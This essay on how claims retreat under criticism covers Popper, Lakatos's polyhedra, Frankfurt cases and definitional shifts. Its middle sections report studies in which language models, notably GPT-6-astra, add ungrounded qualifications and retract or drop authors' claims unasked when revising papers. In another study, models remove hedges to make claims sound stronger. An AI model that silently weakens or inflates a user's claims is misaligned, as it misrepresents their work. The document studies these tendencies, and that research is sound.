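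Popper hoped to show that one false theory could be closer to the truth than another by comparing their true and false consequences. As the encyclopedia's article on Popper explains, David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed in 1974 that his definition fails for false theories. If one false theory implies more than another, it has more true consequences and also more false ones. A defender who retreats from a false claim to a weaker false claim therefore loses some truths along with the errors, and Popper's definition cannot determine whether the weaker claim is closer to the truth.

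### Necessary truths

The most serious problem for philosophy concerns claims that could not have been false. By both of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because it is true in every possible state of the world. They assumed an ideal listener who knows all of logic and mathematics, and allowed that the same sentence might tell an ordinary person a good deal. Philosophers call the general difficulty the scandal of deduction, because a long and surprising proof seems to teach us something. Jaakko Hintikka's elaborate attempt to solve it was unsuccessful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

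Many philosophical claims are like this. If the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise is true, it is presumably true in every possible world, which is why Frankfurt could attack it with an imaginary case. Its probability is then 1 and its content is zero. If it is false as a claim about every possible world, its probability is 0 and its inf is infinite. The same goes for the version restricted to ordinary circumstances. If both versions are true, both score zero, and the measure shows no loss when a defender retreats from one to the other. If only the restricted version is true, the score falls from infinity to zero, which doesn't show how much the defender gave up either.

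We could instead let P stand for how confident people are in the claim. That gives usable numbers, but they measure how surprising the claim is. Most people find the original principle obvious, so it would score low even though it rules out many cases. A much narrower principle could score higher just because it is odd.

### Comparing lists of defeaters

We can keep Popper's comparison by inclusion, using defeaters in place of observations. The defender lists the kinds of defeater the claim has, and lists them again after each revision. If the new list contains everything on the old one, the defender has given up nothing. If it has lost items and gained none, the revision is a retreat. If it has both lost and gained items, the judge has to look at which defeaters the defender dropped and which they added.

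This works for necessary truths because people can agree that a case would count against a claim without agreeing that the case is possible. A defender of the principle may insist that Jones is not responsible when Black is watching him, or that Frankfurt's story makes no sense, and still accept that the principle would be false if Jones were responsible and could not have done otherwise.

The table applies the method to four versions of the principle. The first is the original, and the second covers only ordinary circumstances. The third makes an exception for people who act from a character they helped to form, and adds that people are responsible for whatever follows from such a character. The fourth keeps the original wording but takes "could" to mean a general ability. We assume that Jones, the guest and the paralyzed man each act on a whim, so the exception for character does not cover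 them.

| Would it count against the principle if... | Original | Ordinary circumstances | Character | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones were responsible, although Black had closed off his alternatives? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| a guest were responsible for staying at a party, unaware that the only door had jammed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| a man were responsible for not helping a stranger, unaware that he had just become paralyzed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
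| Luther were responsible for refusing to recant, although he could do no other? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| a callous man of forty were not responsible, although he freely helped to form his character at fourteen? | No | No | Yes | No |

Restricting the claim to ordinary circumstances is a plain retreat, since it removes Jones from the list and adds nothing. The retreat is fairly small, because the guest and the jammed door are ordinary enough to stay on the list. Writing the list also forces the defender to be more exact. A defender who excludes "people like Black" has to decide whether to exclude the machines and natural forces that could replace him. If they are excluded, it is hard to explain why a jammed door is not.

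The version with the exception for character is no longer open to the Luther case, but it is now open to the case of the callous man, so neither it nor the original says more. The rule that a revision should expose a claim to at least as many defeaters as before does not settle this case by counting rows, because anyone could split the Jones case into three rows by having Black use a threat, a potion or hypnosis. The judge has to ask whether the new defeater is a serious risk to the claim. Here it seems to be, since many people would hesitate to blame the man for choices he made as a boy.

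Reading "could" as a general ability is the largest retreat in the table, although the wording of the principle has not changed. The guest still has the general ability to leave rooms, and Luther can still pronounce the words of a recantation, so neither counts against the principle. Of the original's four defeaters, only the paralyzed man remains. A defender may reply that "could" meant this from the start, in which case the first column was wrong and there was no retreat. This reply is fair if true, and it is easier to believe from someone who wrote the list before hearing about Jones.

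A list of defeaters can still omit some that nobody has thought of, as Popper overlooked one for Lorentz's contraction hypothesis, so it helps to check what each version implies as well. Popper defines a statement's logical content as the class of its consequences that are not true by logic alone. The original principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. The version in which "could" means a general ability does not imply this, because a healthy driver who stays at home is still able to drive, even if the laws of nature guaranteed that he would stay.

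## Claims that shrink when criticism is expected

A judge can compare lists of defeaters only if a claim has two versions. Often there is just one, because a writer who expects criticism can weaken the claim in the first draft. The judge then sees a modest claim that no objection has damaged, and can't tell that the writer first had a bolder one in mind.

A writer can retreat from a claim by qualifying it, narrowing its scope, or withdrawing it. For example, a 2020 paper presented ACML, a method for reducing the messages that cooperating AI agents send each other, and said its results implied that ACML was a general model. Researchers later asked GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, to revise the paragraph containing this claim so that it would hold up under peer review, although nobody had raised an objection. GPT-6-astra wrote that ACML could benefit from certain additions "in the evaluated settings",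 which narrows the scope, and that the findings "do not establish general applicability", which withdraws the claim.

A writer who weakens a claim before hearing any objection usually gives up more content than one who weakens it afterward. Suppose a writer claims that ten cases all have some feature, and each case has an independent 10% chance of being a counterexample. If the critic finds every counterexample, the claim about all ten cases has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving, while the claim that most of them have the feature has more than a 99% chance. A writer who can wait for the critic gives up only the cases that fail, but one who has to commit first doesn't know which cases those will be and can be safe only by giving up most of the claim's content.

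### Measuring retreat

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied the ACML paragraph and 76 others from 20 computer science papers. All the papers first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their authors wrote them without a chatbot. The researchers asked twelve models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. Eight were GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Each model saw only the paragraph and a line about where in the paper it came from.

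Caution is useful when it points to a real limit of the evidence, so the researchers did not simply count cautious words. They had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare every sentence with the original paragraph and look for what they call ungrounded qualifications. A sentence counts as one if it does any of the following:

- It denies that the results show something, as in "these gains do not by themselves establish that...".
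- It raises a doubt, or asks for a check, that the original does not mention.
- It limits a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

The first measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. A sentence that reports a limitation already in the original does not count.

The second measure follows the authors' own claims, of which there were 482. For each one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash decided whether the rewrite kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, limited it to the tested settings, retracted it or dropped it. A claim is retracted if the rewrite denies it in the form the authors gave it. The researchers then calculated two rates:

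softening rate = (claims weakened + claims limited to the tested settings) / all claims

retraction rate = claims retracted / all claims

To test the first measure, they planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations. Claim tracking is less reliable. GPT-6-astra also had the most retractions when two other models did the tracking, but the results often differed on which claims it had retracted.

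The authors' original paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. GPT-4o's rewrites contained 0.02, GPT-5.5's 0.29 and GPT-6-astra's 0.94. Among other developers' models, Grok 4.7 had the highest rate, 0.23, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 0.05. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. The newer GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort, which may explain part of the rise.

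### The drift follows the request

Liao and colleagues then changed the wording of the request. The table gives the results for GPT-6-astra.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
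| Maximize the paper's chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

When GPT-6-astra was asked only to polish, mentioning a conference made little difference to how much it scaled back the claims. It scaled them back most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, but almost as much when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of reviewing, so expected criticism can't be the whole explanation. Any request to check the claims seems to produce most of the effect.

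When asked to maximize the chances of acceptance, GPT-6-astra softened far fewer claims and retracted almost none, even though this request also involves reviewers and the stakes are just as high. One plausible reason is that conferences look for important results as well as defensible ones, so a writer who wants a paper accepted can't weaken its claims too much. A process that selects arguments only for surviving objections doesn't have this limit.

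Models can also strengthen claims when asked to make a text more compelling. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two older models carefully hedged paragraphs and the data behind them, and asked for a version that was "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge. All 45 revisions drifted. When the researchers added rules against going beyond the evidence, the superlatives disappeared, but 28 of the 45 revisions still drifted because the models kept removing hedges. The experiment used only three made-up paragraphs, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

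Both studies used GPT-5.2. It softened 24% of the authors' claims when asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review, and it removed 55 hedges in 15 revisions when asked to make them compelling. So the same model can shrink or inflate claims depending on what the user asks for.

Even so, GPT-6-astra seems to have some tendency to weaken its claims without being asked to check anything. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues gave the models a sheet of facts about a paper's method and results, without the authors' interpretations, and asked them to write the paragraphs themselves. The prompt did not mention reviewers, but GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification into every discussion paragraph. The researchers could observe only what the models wrote, so they don't know which part of training produces this tendency.

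### Three rounds of self-review

Repeated revision exposes a paragraph to actual objections. Liao and colleagues had a model act as a reviewer, list a paragraph's main weaknesses, and revise the paragraph to address them, for three rounds in total. The model could not add new results or experiments, so it could do little to answer an objection except give more explanation or weaken the claim.

After one round of self-criticism, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%. The first two had retracted almost nothing in single rewrites. In one case, the authors had written that their network was more stable, and the model changed this to say explicitly that they were not claiming it was. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications, but retracted only 1.2% of the claims after one round and 4.6% after three. Self-criticism therefore does not always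 lead to retreat, even without new evidence. When the models only polished the paragraphs for three rounds, they retracted almost nothing.

GPT-6-astra's retraction rate fell to 17.4% by the third round, but this may not have been a recovery, because the share of claims that had vanished from its text rose from 8% to 30% over the same rounds. The researchers read twelve of the claims that the models had dropped in later rounds and judged about a third of the omissions defensive. In about half, the claim disappeared when the model responded to the reviewer's request for more precision by rewriting the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope. Meanwhile, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length.

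### Were the authors overclaiming?

These changes would be welcome if the original claims were too strong. To find out, Liao and colleagues asked two PhD students to read the full papers and check the changes GPT-6-astra made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students judged 58 claims, 46 of which the tracking model had marked as retracted. They did not know which model had written the rewrites or what the prompt had been.

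Both students thought the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and disagreed about the rest. Twenty of the changes were to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted, and all 20 were warranted. Four were to claims that both considered well supported, and all four were unnecessary. The students used a stricter standard for retractions than the tracking model did and agreed on only 18, so the retraction rates above may be too high. They considered 13 of those 18 retractions warranted and one unnecessary.

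GPT-6-astra was right to withdraw an explanation of why ALTI, a method for finding which words in a text influence a model's output, worked better on datasets of short sentences. The ALTI paper said that such datasets are simpler, but the comparison did not separate sentence length from the datasets' other features, and the full paper never separates them either. GPT-6-astra made an unnecessary change to another paper's finding that one journal's plain-language summaries simplify more than another's. It objected that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper also contained readability scores that confirmed the finding.

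GPT-6-astra had not seen those scores. It judged single paragraphs, and a claim that goes beyond its paragraph may have support elsewhere in the paper. Its frequent correct judgments suggest that the authors had overclaimed fairly often, especially when explaining their results. They don't show how well GPT-6-astra separates good claims from bad ones, because the students mainly checked claims it had retracted. Liao and colleagues tried to address this by having a model label all 482 claims as supported or overstated. But when two other students checked a sample, they agreed with none of the twelve overstated labels, so the researchers set these labels aside.

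The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 written by GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. It doesn't change what is claimed, so it is not really a retreat, though it can still make the author look careful.

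The students could settle many of these questions because the papers contained results. When a philosopher retreats from a claim about responsibility, there are no results to check, so it is much harder to tell whether she has corrected a mistake or abandoned something true.

### What AI reviewers reward

Selection would discourage needless qualifications if judges marked them down. Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score paragraphs from 1 to 10. They compared versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns with versions the same writer had only polished. GPT-6-astra's more defensive versions scored 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness. The two models flagged these versions as too cautious more often, but gave higher scores even to the ones they flagged.

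The two versions differed in other ways too, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the defensive rewrites. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and soundness by 1.12. The score for contribution fell by 0.62, which is odd, since a disclaimer does not make a finding more significant. The shorter text may explain some of this, because the scores fell most where Grok deleted the most words, but they fell by 0.41 points even where it deleted less than 15%.

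Four PhD students who read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs found the defensive versions harder to read than the polished ones, although the AI reviewers had rated the defensive versions clearer. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the polished versions 5.75 for ease of reading and the defensive ones 5.05. The defensive versions also took more effort to understand (3.60, against 2.55) and made the authors seem less certain (3.38 on a five-point scale, against 4.35). The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the qualifications did not stop them from understanding the text. They did not rate its soundness, and might have preferred the defensive versions if asked to review the paragraphs.

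Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers give cautious writing lower scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a tentative version of each, trying to keep the scientific content the same. All six AI reviewers they tested favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the tentative version higher for only 6%. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models they tried this with. The tentative versions did worst on an automated check of factual consistency, so their content may have changed slightly.

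The two findings may be compatible. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used words like "appears" and "tends to" to vary how sure the authors sounded, and tried to keep the scope of the claims the same. Many of GPT-6-astra's qualifications are stated confidently, with no hedge, such as "These findings do not establish general applicability." The reviewers also had different instructions, since Liao and colleagues told theirs to consider whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph. If both results hold up, a generator trained against such reviewers would learn to claim less while sounding just as sure, and readers would find the change harder to notice than if it had started to sound hesitant.

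Showing the judge the earlier version would help only if the judge notices changes in strength. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the rest of the text was left as it was, and 60 of 77 when a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. It once described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but approved the passage.

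A short checklist of features to compare, such as qualifications, frequency and scope, reduced DeepSeek's wrong approvals of the reworded passages to one in 78. The other three models also improved. The rewording in Kaliutau's published examples makes claims stronger, so judges may be better or worse at noticing when a claim is weakened. He also did not test whether the checklist makes judges reject harmless rewording. Still, the result supports giving the judge a list of what to compare, which a dated record of the arguer's claims would provide.

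### How human peer review changes claims

Scientists also expect criticism of their papers, but many don't weaken their claims in advance. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) used software to compare 446 reports of randomized medical trials before and after peer review. Before review, 202 of the 446 discussion sections acknowledged no limitations. The trial researchers may have feared that admitting weaknesses would hurt their chances of publication.

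After review, the average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87, and 63 of the 202 manuscripts gained at least one. When the researchers adjusted for differences between journals and authors, the estimated increase was smaller and could have been zero. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" hardly changed, going from 2.06% of the text to 2.13%. In the reviews of the two papers whose hedging had changed most, the researchers found requests to tone down some statements and to make others less speculative. Such requests may cancel out. Authors have less reason to make their claims vaguer when critics also object to vagueness.

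Reviewers who look for exaggerations can get authors to withdraw them. PCORI, an American funder of health research, has to publish a final report on every project and asks its reviewers to watch for spin, which is reporting that makes results look better than they are. Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, found that reviewers had flagged spin in 55 of 64 reports. The reports' authors changed 38 of these and for nine others gave a satisfactory reason for not doing so. Some authors could therefore answer a criticism without weakening their claims, which Liao and colleagues' models could rarely do without access to the full paper.

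Authors who had toned down claims for PCORI's reviewers apparently felt free to repeat them in journals. Of 44 journal articles to which the reviewers' comments also applied, 27 contained the same spin. The proportion was similar whether the journal had accepted the article before the PCORI review (63%) or after it (58%).

Larger comparisons of preprints with published articles suggest that conclusions usually survive. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and published abstracts of 184 biomedical papers. Most changes to conclusions were small, and some strengthened them while others weakened them. A main conclusion changed substantially in 7.2% of the papers unrelated to COVID-19 and in 17.2% of those about it. Only one paper contradicted its preprint. The comparison includes changes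 unrelated to reviewers and omits preprints that no journal had published, whose claims may have been the weakest.

### Filtering objections before the writer sees them

If expecting objections makes models weaken their claims, one remedy is to control which objections the writer sees. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, first tried giving the writer every objection, along with an estimate of how likely a normal reader was to raise it, and telling the writer to ignore the unlikely ones. This backfired when the writer answered an objection that had only an estimated 10% chance of being raised.

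Chang therefore split the work between three separate runs of the same model. A reviewer lists questions about the draft. A filter estimates how likely an ordinary, knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or challenge the text on each point, and passes on those above a threshold, normally 50%. The writer starts fresh and sees only the points the filter passed on, restated as things to explain. A second list of constructive questions goes into an optional section on future work.

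Chang tested this on 25 short drafts about business projects, which the writer had to expand into reports of about 500 words. With the filter, the number of needlessly defensive statements in the reports fell from 59 to two, and the share of the drafts' claims that the reports kept rose from 80% to 93%. Telling the writer to avoid defensive writing instead left seven such statements and led to 51 unsupported factual additions, compared with none under the filter. One model made all these judgments, and no human checked them.

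A much simpler instruction did about as well as the filter. When Chang told the writer that it need not consider doubts or claims absent from the draft, only one defensive statement remained and the reports kept 487 of 509 claims, or 96%. The filter's advantage must be that it lets some criticism through, which this instruction does not. But even useful criticism can make the writer drop unrelated claims. When the writer received broad objections that each raised several issues, it kept only 80 of 201 unrelated claims, or 40%. Splitting the objections into single questions raised the share to 70%, and telling the writer not to weaken other claims raised it to 88%.

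The filter's main weakness is that Chang tells it to select objections by estimating how likely readers are to raise them, regardless of whether they are correct or how serious they are. That may be fine for a business report, whose readers mostly want to understand the project. In philosophy, a decisive objection can be one that hardly anyone would think of. Few readers in 1968 would have challenged the principle of alternate possibilities by imagining a man like Black, so such a filter would probably have kept Frankfurt's example from the principle's defenders.

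## Repairing a definition after each counterexample

When philosophers see a good counterexample to a definition, they usually try to repair the definition. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and demands it back after going mad. A defender of Cephalus could add "unless the lender has gone mad", and Socrates could look for another case. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) note in *The Counterexample Game* that philosophy graduate students sometimes trade repairs and counterexamples like this to pass the time.

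Nearly every repair handles the counterexample that prompted it, so a judge who checks only that will accept bad repairs along with good ones. Good and bad repairs are easiest to tell apart in mathematics, where people can often work out afterward which were good.

### A formula about solids

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a teacher and some quarrelsome students discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then according to a formula that Leonhard Euler proposed around 1750,

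V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a thin rubber surface. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face is gone, we now need to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the flat shapes until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
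3. Remove the triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students then find solids that break the formula.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cubic hollow sealed inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
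| Picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

A student called Delta replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. When another student joins two pyramids along an edge, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, Delta adds a condition about how planes cut through a solid. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. It keeps the wording of Euler's formula and changes the meaning of "polyhedron". Lakatos took the condition about planes from Ernest de Jonquières, who defended the formula in 1890 and may not have noticed that his definition also excluded some harmless solids with dents. Another student, Alpha, suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2.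 The formula would then be safe, but it would give no information about solids.

A defender can also redescribe the counterexample. One star-shaped solid has 12 five-pointed faces, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A student called Rho insists that its faces are 60 triangles, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both descriptions are legitimate, but Rho accepts only the one that saves the formula.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a student called Beta accepts that the counterexamples are polyhedra and restricts the formula instead. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. Beta first excludes solids with hollows and tunnels, and then solids like the joined pyramids. The small cube on top of the larger one has none of these features, so it would have refuted this version too. Beta also tries a much safer restriction, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. But this excludes some polyhedra that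 satisfy the formula. If you push the middle of one of a cube's faces inward, so that the face becomes four triangles, the cube is no longer convex, but 9 − 16 + 9 is still 2. Beta also chose convexity without checking whether the proof needs it.

The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that failed. If you cut a face out of the picture frame, you cannot stretch the rest flat, so the first step fails. The teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if this step works for it, and restricts the formula to simple polyhedra. The small cube on top of the larger one is simple, so another step must fail. The larger cube's top is a ring around the small cube's base, and a line drawn from the outside of the ring to the inside adds an edge without adding a face. The teacher therefore also requires that any diagonal drawn across a face cut it in two. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, because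 the teacher has added the failed lemmas (intermediate claims in the proof) to the theorem as conditions.

Even this is a retreat if we compare lists of defeaters, because the picture frame no longer counts against the theorem. A student called Omega likewise complains that each new condition makes the theorem more certain but reduces its content. But the teacher knows what each condition is for and gives up less than Beta does, since the theorem still covers the dented cube. Lakatos has another student point out that the conditions must come from the proof. Otherwise, someone could exclude an awkward solid with few edges by requiring every polyhedron to have at least 17 edges, which would also exclude the cube.

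Mathematicians eventually found a better repair, which Henri Poincaré proved in 1895, as Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*. For a polyhedron with a single connected surface, no ring-shaped faces and g tunnels,

V − E + F = 2 − 2g

The picture frame has one tunnel, so the total should be 0, and it is. Any other total would refute the new formula, so the picture frame is a possible defeater again. The formula also helps explain an odd case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. A cube with a square hole drilled through it has two ring-shaped faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so it satisfies Euler's original formula despite its tunnel. This happens because the tunnel lowers the total by two and each ring raises it by one. Someone who had simply excluded tunnels would have had no reason to investigate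 the case.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether trying to prove conjectures helps find the right concepts. They built a system of AI agents that makes conjectures about data on surfaces and tries to prove them, and compared it with versions missing some of its parts. The system used Betti numbers, which count a shape's holes, significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable. Mathematicians originally arrived at this concept by trying to prove things, and the researchers thought it was hard to spot from patterns in the data alone.

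### Repairs without a proof

People can rarely prove a philosophical definition, but they usually have some reason for proposing it. Suppose we define lying as saying something you don't believe. An actor on stage is a counterexample. We could exempt actors, but then we would also need exemptions for novelists and people telling jokes. Or we could ask why it seemed to matter whether speakers believe what they say. A plausible answer is that liars present something they don't believe as true, which the actor isn't doing. So we could define lying as asserting something you don't believe. This definition also excludes novelists and people telling jokes, so they don't need separate exemptions.

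Comparing lists of defeaters doesn't show why this repair is better than exempting actors, because a full definition classifies every case as lying or not lying. Exempting actors changes their classification from lying to not lying, which could be wrong just as the old one was. In that sense, the exemption doesn't reduce the definition's content. A judge can instead check whether the repair also classifies other cases correctly, especially cases nobody had in mind when writing it.

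### Fifty rounds

Drucker, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, had language models revise definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert, lying and forgiving. Drucker wrote a short starting definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for friend. A model then described a realistic counterexample, and another model, or another copy of the same one, revised the definition. Drucker and Mahowald instructed the revising model not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

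In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. Both versions were run six times per concept. Newer models have since replaced all four and might do better. Opus 4.5 also judged whether each counterexample was valid, meaning that the definition got the case wrong, and rated the definitions' accuracy and conciseness from 1 to 5.

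Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. Although instructed to avoid bad repairs, the models often responded to valid counterexamples by adding lists of exceptions, so such an instruction is apparently not enough.

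Drucker and Mahowald had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the conditions in each definition from the Opus runs. Definitions of forgiving someone nearly always required giving up resentment, but the condition that an expert must understand the principles of a subject appeared or disappeared about four times in a ten-round run. This could happen if one critic mentions a brilliant craftsman who can't explain the principles, so the model drops the condition, and the next mentions someone who has memorized every answer without understanding any, so the model restores it. In half of the runs, the models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, but this did not make the counterexamples any better. The definitions changed in much the same way in the 50-round version.

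For some concepts, the process of repairing a definition may never end. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no feature that all of them share. If he was right, nobody can define a game by a short list of conditions, though Bernard Suits later defended such a definition. Similarly, a student in Lakatos's dialogue worries that every true generalization about polyhedra might be infinitely long.

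### Why did fewer counterexamples succeed?

The definitions may have improved until there was little left to criticize, in which case a critic who had to produce a counterexample would usually produce a bad one. Or the definitions may have become so long that the critic could no longer find their flaws.

The first explanation probably accounts for some of the early decline, since the definitions became more accurate in the first two rounds. But accuracy then stayed flat for the remaining 48 rounds while the share of valid counterexamples kept falling, which better definitions can't easily explain. The evidence is not conclusive, because a five-point scale could miss small improvements. Opus may also have found long definitions hard to assess, which could make its accuracy ratings for the later rounds too high or too low. A more informative test would be to have people apply the early and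 late definitions to new cases and count the mistakes.

By the end, 91% of counterexamples failed, compared with 52% at the start, so a judge who considered only survival would strongly prefer the late definitions. But Opus rated them no more accurate than the second-round definitions, which were much shorter.

### Objections that were not real

Many of the repairs were also unnecessary. The models had to revise the definition after every counterexample, but the judge, Opus, accepted only 21% of the counterexamples it checked in the 50-round runs, and 36% of those in its own ten-round runs.

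Human judges were stricter still. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students assessed 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus runs. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a judge disagreed with Opus, Opus had accepted the counterexample and the judge had rejected it.

Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the claim that a game is an activity done for fun. Another counterexample was children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five human raters denied that this was a game. If they are right, a definition that required rules had nothing wrong with it, and a model that dropped the requirement made the definition worse. The human raters are not a perfect standard either, since any two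 of them agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples. But their majority verdicts matched Opus's more often than chance would explain, so the judgments were not arbitrary.

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, thinks human philosophers make a similar mistake. They often treat a single convincing thought experiment as a refutation, although some natural reactions to imagined cases are wrong. He compares this to fitting a curve to measurements. With n measurements of y at different values of x, you can always find an equation of the form

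y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + ... + aₙ

that passes exactly through all of them. If one measurement is wrong, the curve passes through that one too. New measurements almost never fall on the old curve, so you need a longer equation, which may behave quite differently between the points. Scientists call this overfitting. They usually prefer a simpler curve that misses some points, partly because a bad measurement then stands out.

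By analogy, a definition with a clause for every counterexample will accommodate mistaken counterexamples as easily as real ones. This may be partly why the models' definitions kept growing without becoming more accurate. Williamson prefers a simple theory that conflicts with a few of our judgments, at least until we know whether those judgments are correct.

In a review of Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Greco (2025) calls Williamson a "bullet biter", someone who accepts a theory's strange consequences instead of changing it. Williamson believes, for example, that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not bald. Whether this is admirable or stubborn depends on how well the simple theory explains other cases. If it explains many that its author never considered, one conflicting judgment may well be a mistake. The claim that a game is an activity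 done for fun can't be defended this way, because professional players are a large and familiar group, and all five human raters agreed that the poker player was playing a game.

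## Changing what a word means, and tests that detect it

Someone who defines a game as an activity done for fun can also answer the counterexample of the stressed poker professional by stretching the word "fun". If it covers anything absorbing, the professional is having fun after all. This is a definitional shift, in which the defender keeps a sentence but changes what one of its words means. It is harder to notice than an ordinary retreat because the drafts before and after it can be identical.

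### No true Scotsman

The philosopher Antony Flew gave the best-known example. In his 1975 version, a patriotic Scot reads in his Sunday paper about a sex offender in the English town of Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday, the same paper reports an even worse case involving Mr Angus McSporran of Aberdeen. The reader ought to withdraw his claim, or weaken it to one about most Scots. Instead he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. If committing the crime is enough to show that a man is not a true Scotsman, no news report can refute this new claim, but we also learn nothing from it about how people from Scotland behave.

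Paul Edwards distinguished two ways of changing a word's meaning in a 1949 article on Bertrand Russell's doubts about induction. A high redefinition demands more than the ordinary meaning does. Edwards imagines someone who says there are no physicians in New York, but who means by "physician" a person with a medical degree who can cure any illness in under two minutes. A low redefinition demands less, as when someone calls everybody with a first-aid certificate a physician. Critics of a belief can redefine words as well as its defenders. Edwards thought Russell made a high redefinition of "reason" when he doubted that past sunrises give us any reason to expect another, because Russell was demanding that a reason be conclusive.

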